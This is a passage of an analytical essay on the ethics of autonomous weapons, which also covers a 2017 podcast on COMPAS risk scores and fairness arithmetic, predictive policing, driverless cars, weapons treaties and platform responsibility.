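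They explain it by comparing soldiers with the police. Normally you have a claim against anyone locking you in a room. But everyone has a duty to support just institutions, and the police could not protect your neighbours if every suspect could insist on that claim. So you cede it to officers who follow due process, including foreign police when you travel. A soldier has a similar duty towards foreign armies that protect their own people. The authors therefore model him as ceding his claim not to be targeted, provided that his enemies represent a basically just state and follow the rules of war. His enemies cede the same claim to him, which lets him do his job.

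This can be true even if the soldier never signed or said anything. He has not waived his right to life, since that would allow anybody to kill him. He still has a complaint if an enemy kills him for fun or in a way that causes needless pain.

Rebera and Wood (2025) discuss another account of why soldiers may kill each other. On this contentious but widely held view, the risk each side imposes on the other makes the harm permissible. That makes it hard to justify killing by an officer who sends an autonomous weapon from a safe distance, but also killing by a drone pilot in an office. Skerker and colleagues want to object to the autonomous weapon without objecting to the drone.

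### Who can receive the permission?

Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who targets a soldier wrongs him unless he has ceded to them his claim not to be targeted.
2. Soldiers can cede this claim only to beings that bear duties.
3. A being that bears duties must be able to appreciate the value of human life.
4. An autonomous weapon cannot do that.
5. So soldiers cannot cede their claim to an autonomous weapon.
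6. An officer's own permission to kill does not include permission to hand the task to something that could not receive it.
7. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill a soldier wrongs him.

Step 2 is about reciprocity. Someone who holds a permission has to be able to judge when to use it. For example, a landlord entitled to evict a tenant may decide to wait because the tenant is seriously ill. Adults don't cede rights to toddlers or toasters because neither can weigh such things. The authors think that an army of trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths would wrong the soldiers it attacked for a similar reason.

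Steps 3 and 4 depend on how people come to value life. You understand how much another person's life matters to them partly because your own matters to you. You have worked at projects and felt bad when they failed, and you know that you will die. A weapon can log everything it has done, but the authors cannot conceive of it fearing death. They rank it below a sociopath in this respect, since a sociopath values his own life. Semler thinks a being without feelings could know what it owes people, so these are the steps she would reject.

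For step 6, they give the example of a client who lets her accountant see her financial records. The accountant may not send them to another firm to assess. Similarly, the artilleryman has allowed enemy soldiers to target him, but they may not delegate this to a machine.

The other firm is presumably staffed by adults who bear duties, and the accountant does wrong only because his client never agreed to let them see her records. He could probably run the same records through tax software, which bears no duties, without betraying her. So the example is of limited help until we know whether the weapon is more like the other firm or the software.

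The argument also has a gap between steps 5 and 6. Although a machine cannot hold a permission, a person can hold a permission to use one. A patient can agree to let her surgeon start a robot that decides where to cut, without ceding anything to the robot. The artilleryman could likewise cede to enemy officers his claim against attack by autonomous weapons, and he might have good reason to if these weapons were better at sparing the wounded. Skerker and colleagues could reply that soldiers have not accepted this as part of their profession. That is plausible today, but the objection would then depend on how soldiers currently understand their work. Like Sparrow's argument from convention, it could lose its force if attitudes changed.

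### A gun and a weapon that chooses

The authors say that when a soldier fires a gun, it is the soldier who targets the enemy, not the gun. A missile officer on a submarine also makes the targeting decision himself, and can feel its weight though he never sees the result. But an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so the authors think the officer who launched it does not count as targeting the man it kills.

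This is hard to reconcile with what Jenkins and Purves wrote in 2016, and they seem to have changed their minds. They can say that they were rejecting Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and others, and that they later found a better one. But in 2016 they thought that sending the weapons could be consistent with respect if it saved civilians, whereas in 2020 they say that the weapons disrespect the soldiers they kill, however accurate they are.

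A footnote that Jenkins and Purves wrote in 2016 is easier to reconcile with the later paper. They said that AlphaGo and Watson, which had beaten human champions at Go and at a television quiz, made worries about machine "understanding" moot, but they were talking about how well a machine performs. In 2020 they say that a machine lacks the understanding it would need to hold a permission, and a machine could lack that understanding and still perform very well.

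Mines are a harder case for the new distinction. The soldier who buries a mine doesn't pick out the man who steps on it. If he still counts as targeting that man, because he decided to kill whoever walked there, then an officer may count as targeting whoever fits the description he gives an autonomous weapon. Sparrow's definition of "autonomous" might help. He reserves the term for weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, it is somewhat uncertain whom they will attack and why. The better an officer can foresee what the weapon will do, the more natural it is to say that he chose the target.

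### From using a capacity to having one

The 2020 paper also repairs the objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons. It concedes the point Young later pressed, that this objection "cuts both ways", since machines have no evil motives either. The new argument depends on whether a soldier *can* act for moral reasons, not on whether he does. A racist who is able to see the artilleryman as valuable, but never bothers to, still bears duties, so the artilleryman can cede his claim to the racist.

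The authors therefore no longer have to assume that most soldiers have good motives. But it is less clear why an unused capacity should matter to the man who dies, since the racist gives him no more consideration than the machine does. Perhaps it matters because he can demand respect from the racist and resent him for withholding it, whereas resenting a machine would be pointless. That brings the argument close to Sparrow's responsibility gap, and the authors think they can explain why the gap matters. If nobody can answer for a soldier's death, they say, then whatever killed him was not something to which he had ceded his claim.

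### Is the weapon a tool or an agent?

An anonymous referee posed a dilemma to the authors. If a weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, it is a tool, and the officer does the killing. But a weapon sophisticated enough to weigh civilian lives against military gain must appreciate the value of life, so soldiers could cede their claim to life. The authors accept the first point, but reply that a sophisticated weapon could follow the rules as well as people do without any moral understanding, because it would get fewer facts wrong and react faster.

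This shows that a machine could obey the rules without being a moral agent. They also need to show that such a machine can take over the act of targeting from the officer. Their example of trained dogs is more useful here, since a dog that attacks a sentry is neither a moral agent nor a mere tool like a rifle. But setting dogs on people is wrong partly because dogs maul them and don't recognise surrender. If a dog killed instantly and only ever attacked armed soldiers, probably fewer people would think that its handler had wronged the sentry, though some still would.

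Michael Robillard argues that an autonomous weapon carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it and doesn't decide anything itself, so its designers are responsible for the deaths it causes. Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise, they argue, soldiers might be allowed to kill an elderly engineer because of an aircraft he helped design 30 years ago.

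That is a good reason not to treat engineers as combatants, but it doesn't show that the machine decides. If Robillard is right, the officer has at most relied on other people's judgment about whom to shoot, as soldiers do whenever they follow rules of engagement that someone else wrote. The authors say only that settling whether machine learning could produce real decisions would take a complicated discussion, but their argument seems to need an answer to that question.

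### Soldiers who may never have ceded the right

Revisionist philosophers such as Jeff McMahan reject the moral equality of combatants. They argue that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no right to kill those who resist them. If so, whether killing the artilleryman wrongs him depends largely on what he is fighting for. If he is helping to invade a peaceful neighbour, he may have lost his claim against attack by either a pilot or a robot. If he is defending his country, an invader who kills him wrongs him even if that invader is human.

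Skerker has defended moral equality against the revisionists in his own book. The 2020 paper argues more briefly that no international authority can say definitively which side is just, so a rule that let only the just side fight would be unworkable. This is a strong argument for equal laws, but a revisionist can accept equal laws and still think the two sides are not morally equal.

Conscripts are a problem even for people who accept the doctrine. The authors consider soldiers who enlisted voluntarily and set aside the more complicated case of conscripts. If the artilleryman's government drafted him against his will, perhaps he ceded no claim, in which case a human enemy wrongs him too. Or perhaps his duty to support just institutions is enough for him to cede it, whether or not he enlisted. The authors similarly think civilians cede their claim against proportionate collateral harm, though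 again only to beings that bear duties. But if that duty can require a conscript to accept attack by human enemies, it is not obvious why it could not require him to accept attack by a more careful machine.

The authors may not find all this very troubling. Only some of them accept moral equality, and the authors mainly want to explain why many people find autonomous weapons grotesque. Someone who believes in moral equality could feel that way even if the doctrine is false. One author doesn't feel that being killed by a robot would be worse than being killed by a terrorist. But they also say they have found a genuine new objection to the weapons, and it is genuine only if its premises are true. They don't claim that the objection rules out all use of the weapons, and they take no position on whether it outweighs the lives the weapons might save.

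In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) thinks that objections like these must be mistaken. He imagines two states that agree to settle a war by having only robots fight, in an empty zone. Nobody would die, yet he argues that Sparrow's account of respect and the 2015 argument about reasons would both forbid it. The 2020 argument probably would not, because the robots in his example never target a soldier.

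A better test might be software that plans an attack for people to carry out. Sparrow's later essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited*, moves from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. Suppose a program selects every target and a tired operator approves each strike after two seconds. On the 2020 account, he seems to wrong none of the soldiers he kills, because he bears duties and makes the final decision, whereas an officer who thought for a week before sending a single autonomous weapon would wrong the soldier it killed.

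## The 2017 podcast on sentencing software, driverless cars and weapons treaties

A judge who reads a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk before passing sentence is the civilian counterpart of an operator who approves a program's targets. Jenkins discussed such judges in the podcast episode *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released it on 31 March 2017. Ariel Conn interviewed Jenkins and Matt Scherer, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, who studies how the law should treat AI. They then discussed driverless cars, weapons and fake news.

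Jenkins offered an easy test for whether a decision is a moral one, which is whether it distributes benefits and burdens, or makes some people better off and others worse off. Setting bail passes this test, and so does deciding how hard a car should brake, even if the engineers think of that as a technical matter. The test is better at finding moral decisions than at ruling them out, since many deontologists would say that breaking a promise to a dead friend is wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. But Jenkins wanted the test for finding them. He thought developers had put AI to work on such decisions before they understood how it made them.

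### Risk scores in court

His main example was COMPAS, the company Northpointe's software for estimating how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, which they answer themselves or officials fill in from criminal records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years.

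Jenkins overstated the software's error rate when he said that it made mistakes about half the time. ProPublica called it "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", but the counts in its technical account, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, show that COMPAS classified 4,716 of 7,214 defendants correctly, or about 65%, if a medium or high score counts as predicting another crime.

He was right that the mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again in the two years, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk.

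Jenkins added that black defendants as a group were getting longer sentences as a result. ProPublica's figures cannot show this, because Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Judges elsewhere did use them in sentencing. In Wisconsin, lawyers on both sides had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, overturned the deal and gave him two years in state prison. One of Northpointe's founders later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the scores.

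Northpointe replied that COMPAS was unbiased because the defendants it flagged were about equally likely to be arrested again, whether black or white. Among those flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. The company said unequal error rates were a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups whose scores are distributed differently. In their response, ProPublica's journalists agreed that COMPAS would be expected to flag more black defendants, who as a group were more likely to be arrested again. But they thought Northpointe was considering only the judge's perspective and not the defendant's.

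### Why equal accuracy and equal errors conflict

Both sides could be right about the numbers. For example, suppose half of one group and a fifth of another reoffend, and a score flags the right number of people in each group but not always the right people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
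| Flagged but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but people who will never reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The reason is arithmetic. Let b be the share of a group who reoffend, t the share of those reoffenders whom the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is

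f = t × (1 − v)/v × b/(1 − b).

Here t and v are both 60% in each group, so the first two terms multiply to 0.4. The last term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so f is 40% for group A and 10% for group B. It can't be equal across the groups unless t or v changes in at least one of them. If the score wrongly flagged only 10% of group A's non-reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flagged still reoffended, it could flag only about 12 people in that group and would miss more than 40 of the 50 reoffenders.

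Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general version of this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They wanted a given score to mean the same probability of reoffending in each group, and the average score to be the same across groups, both for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders. They showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts everybody perfectly. The proof applies however someone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict.

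Someone therefore has to choose between the measures. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal rates of wrongful flags as a measure of fairness, and notes that reoffending rates differ much more between men and women than between races. A score that was equally reliable for both sexes would therefore tend to wrongly flag more men than women, and it is not obvious that this would be unfair to men. COMPAS was not equally reliable for both sexes. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of the men it rated high risk reoffended but only 47.5% of the women did, so a judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would have been too hard on the women.

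The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. Northpointe's measure seems the right one for a judge who wants to know what a score indicates about the person in front of her. She can't be more lenient to the people who will not reoffend, because she doesn't know who they are. But that doesn't mean the state may ignore who bears the burden of its mistakes. Jenkins's test was about burdens, and an unnecessary night in jail is a burden even if the score that led to it was as reliable as any other.

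Jenkins also complained that it was difficult to explain why the errors differed by race when COMPAS had no question about race. The arithmetic explains much of the difference, and would even if Northpointe had not kept its formula secret. It may not explain all of it, because ProPublica found that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending.

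### Arrests are not crimes

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it made little difference to the error rates that had caused the controversy.

A more serious problem is that "reoffending" here means being arrested again. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime, but police arrest 30 of those 40 in one group and 15 in the other. The records would show the first group reoffending at twice the rate of the second, and a score that fitted the records perfectly would wrongly rate its members as twice as likely, on average, to commit another crime.

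Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this undermines the usual claim that making a score fairer makes it less accurate. Correcting for race may make a score worse at predicting arrests but no worse, or even better, at predicting what courts care about. They also find that models like COMPAS add to the racial bias already in the data. But they acknowledge that nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested, so it is hard to know how large a correction should be.

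Courts and parole boards across the United States still use such scores, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. When Conn asked what a defendant could do about one, Scherer said that an appeal was possible but that he saw no clear way to hold the designers accountable. Eric Loomis had already appealed after a Wisconsin judge cited his COMPAS score and sentenced him to eight and a half years. Eight months before the podcast, the state's highest court said that judges could consider the scores but could not rely on them alone or use them to decide how severe a sentence should be, as MPR News reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that a high score would still make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence.

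### Predicting where crimes will happen

Jenkins later worked with Purves on software that tells police where to patrol. *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins 2023) gives detailed advice to developers, police departments and community groups. One danger is a feedback loop in which officers find vandalism on a street they patrol, their reports go into the data, and the software sends them back to find more. Purves and Jenkins therefore recommend leaving crimes that officers discover themselves out of the data. They also suggest changing the recommended areas at least daily and having the software penalize returning to a place that police have just patrolled.

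Calls from the public are a better source, but they are biased too, because people who trust the police are more likely to call. If calls go up after a new patrol begins, crime may be rising, or residents may be more willing to report it.

Purves and Jenkins also face the conflict between fairness measures. They describe one alternative, requiring that the system be justifiable to each person it affects. This avoids the conflict because it doesn't compare error rates between groups, but someone would have to decide how many prevented burglaries could justify a mistaken arrest to the person arrested. They admit that this requirement is demanding. They do not call for a moratorium, but they say that if police and developers cannot meet their standards, it may be wrong to use the software at all.

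*Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using the crime-forecasting system PredPol in 2020 after years of local resistance, and that Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing soon afterwards. But more police departments than ever were using some kind of data-driven method.

In the abstract of a talk in ISI's *Seminars and Events*, Jenkins proposed an objection to predictive policing that would count as in-principle, since it would apply even if the software were accurate and unbiased. The practice could erode public trust, and people who distrust the police stop cooperating with them, which makes the whole justice system work worse. But this depends on how residents react, which may depend on what police do with the predictions. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*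 (2025), Renée Cummings noted that the risks are low if a prediction leads to better lighting or a cleaner park, and high if it leads to harassment or illegal searches. Better lighting seems unlikely to reduce trust in the police much.

### Do driverless cars make moral choices?

Jenkins thought carmakers were being glib. Some denied that choosing when to brake or steer was a moral decision, and others said the right answer was obvious. Others granted that some cases were hard but thought them too rare to justify delaying the technology. Jenkins replied that tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year and hundreds of thousands are injured, so choices about whom to harm cannot be rare.

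That doesn't follow, because a driver who falls asleep and hits a tree dies without anybody choosing between one person and another. Jenkins had stressed such crashes a few months earlier in *Autonomous Vehicles Ethics & Law* (2016), a report for the think tank New America. He argued there for driverless cars because they do not get sleepy, distracted or angry. He put American road deaths at 30,000 to 35,000 a year and attributed about 94% of crashes to driver error. If driverless cars prevented all the deaths from driver error, and these were 94% of the total, about 2,000 a year would remain, and only some of those would involve a choice between people. This is too optimistic, since real cars will make new mistakes. Still, the stronger his case for the cars is, the less often they should face the choices he was worried about.

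He could have reached his conclusion without counting crashes. A car that gives a cyclist more room drives closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts a little risk from the cyclist to other people. It makes decisions like this all day. Suppose one setting adds a one in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist each time a car passes, and a country's cars pass cyclists 10 billion times a year. That setting would kill about 100 more cyclists a year, even if no car ever faced a dramatic choice. By Jenkins's own test, choosing that setting is plainly a moral decision.

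Philosophers have moved in this direction. Much early writing about driverless cars relied on the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. In 2022 Jenkins, David Černý and Tomáš Hříbek published *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, a collection meant to move beyond it. According to the Czech Academy of Sciences' description of the book, very few philosophers still accept the trolley problem as a perfect analogy for what the cars will face. The opening chapter, by Nicholas Evans, is about how the cars distribute risk, which is harder for a manufacturer to dismiss as rare because every car on the road does it.

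### A treaty without an in-principle objection

Conn worried that rich countries would have autonomous weapons and poor countries would be attacked with them. Jenkins called this a secondary concern because it does not show that the weapons are wrong in themselves, and he still found that hard to establish. But he was very sympathetic to the view that a world where nobody had them would be better than one where only some countries did, and said this might well be his own position.

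Scherer pointed out that unequal access is a problem with almost any military technology. He was more afraid of the speed of autonomous weapons. Once they react faster than people can, he thought, only other autonomous weapons will be able to stop them, and it will be hard to find a point where a human can still make a decision. This worry would remain even if the weapons never hit a civilian.

A government could support a treaty for either reason without believing that the weapons are wrong in themselves. It might think that giving them up alone would be foolish but that everyone would be safer if its rivals gave them up too. But if the weapons did spare civilians, as Jenkins was willing to suppose, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths in the wars that still happened. Supporters of a ban would have to show that it prevented enough wars, or enough escalation, to outweigh those deaths.

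Jenkins thought that international norms could influence even countries that had not agreed to them. The United States never joined the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, but he said that it would face roughly the same backlash for using them as if it had joined. He also thought such norms were fragile. Western scientists had an informal understanding that nobody would edit the genes of human embryos, and were shocked when a Chinese team announced that it had done so. He concluded that countries should work hard for formal, enforceable agreements on AI and autonomous weapons. That summer he published "Averting the moral free-for-all of autonomous weapons" in the Fletcher Forum on World Affairs.

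The landmine treaty has since proved more fragile than his example suggested. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania moved to leave it because they feared Russia. If countries that feel threatened will leave a formal treaty with a strong stigma behind it, they may also leave one on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors can recognise a landmine, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire may look exactly like one that does not.

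The landmine treaty's origins are more encouraging. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a ban there. Canada and other supporters of a landmine ban faced a similar obstacle in the 1990s and negotiated their treaty separately with whoever was willing to sign. A group of countries could do the same for autonomous weapons. The countries most likely to build them might stay out, and the ban would then depend on the kind of stigma Jenkins described.

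### Who answers for what a system does

Scherer thought autonomous weapons would blur the now fairly clear rules on when a soldier, a commander or a state is responsible. He said it would seem almost unfair to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a system learned after leaving its control. This is close to Sparrow's responsibility gap, but Scherer wanted a legal remedy, with specific rules that assign responsibility in advance.

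Such rules could settle who pays for an injury but leave open who deserves blame. A law might make a car's manufacturer compensate everyone the car injures, even if its engineers did nothing wrong. That would greatly help the injured and give the company a reason to be careful. But it would not satisfy someone who thinks, as Sparrow does, that we owe it to people killed in war that a human being can justly be held responsible for their deaths.

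Scherer was also fairly hopeful about companies regulating themselves. He acknowledged the usual objection that an industry writes rules to suit itself, which he called the "fox guarding the hen house" problem. But he thought the internet was making the economy less centralised, which might make industry standards more useful again, and that the big AI companies were unusually open about their work. He expected governments to be a greater obstacle to transparency than companies. Northpointe, whose secrecy Jenkins had just complained about, was already a counterexample.

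For their 2023 report, Jenkins and Purves discussed a voluntary scheme in which companies would pay an independent body to test policing software, as makers of electrical goods pay for safety certification. Company representatives agreed that the process was too slow for machine learning and quite expensive. Purves and Jenkins thought it could still work if customers and community groups demanded it, although that is a lot to expect of a police department with a shrinking budget.

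Jenkins and Scherer disagreed most clearly about Facebook, which had spread many false stories during the 2016 election. Scherer thought it unfair to blame the company, because Facebook would be almost useless if it had to vet every link before a user could share it. Jenkins answered that Facebook also decides which stories to promote. Mark Zuckerberg had said that he wanted it to be people's main source of news. Jenkins thought the company could not take over a newspaper editor's role, profit from it and then disclaim an editor's obligations. He recalled that within three days of Facebook removing the human moderators from its list of trending stories, the algorithms were promoting fake ones.

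Jenkins seems to have the better argument, since checking a few hundred trending stories is a much smaller job than checking everything that users post. Scherer also doubted that Facebook's best efforts would be enough, because many users only want to see their own opinions confirmed. He may have been right, but an editor is at fault for printing whatever sells, not for getting a story wrong after checking it carefully. Jenkins also had doubts about Facebook's new button for reporting suspicious stories, because he thought there would have been no problem to solve if users were good at spotting fake news.

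He did not think the algorithm excused Facebook. Perhaps nobody there chose to promote a particular false story, just as no officer chooses the particular man an autonomous weapon kills. But people at Facebook chose to let software promote stories, and they could see within days what it was doing and change it, whereas an officer usually can't take back a missile.

Jenkins returned to online platforms in a 2025 paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, "Threads and Needles: A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Online Toxicity". In value-sensitive design, designers work out whose interests a product affects, and which values are at stake, while they can still change how it works. For example, a social network's designers could ask whether a reply button encourages people to pile on to a stranger, and do so before millions of people have used the button.
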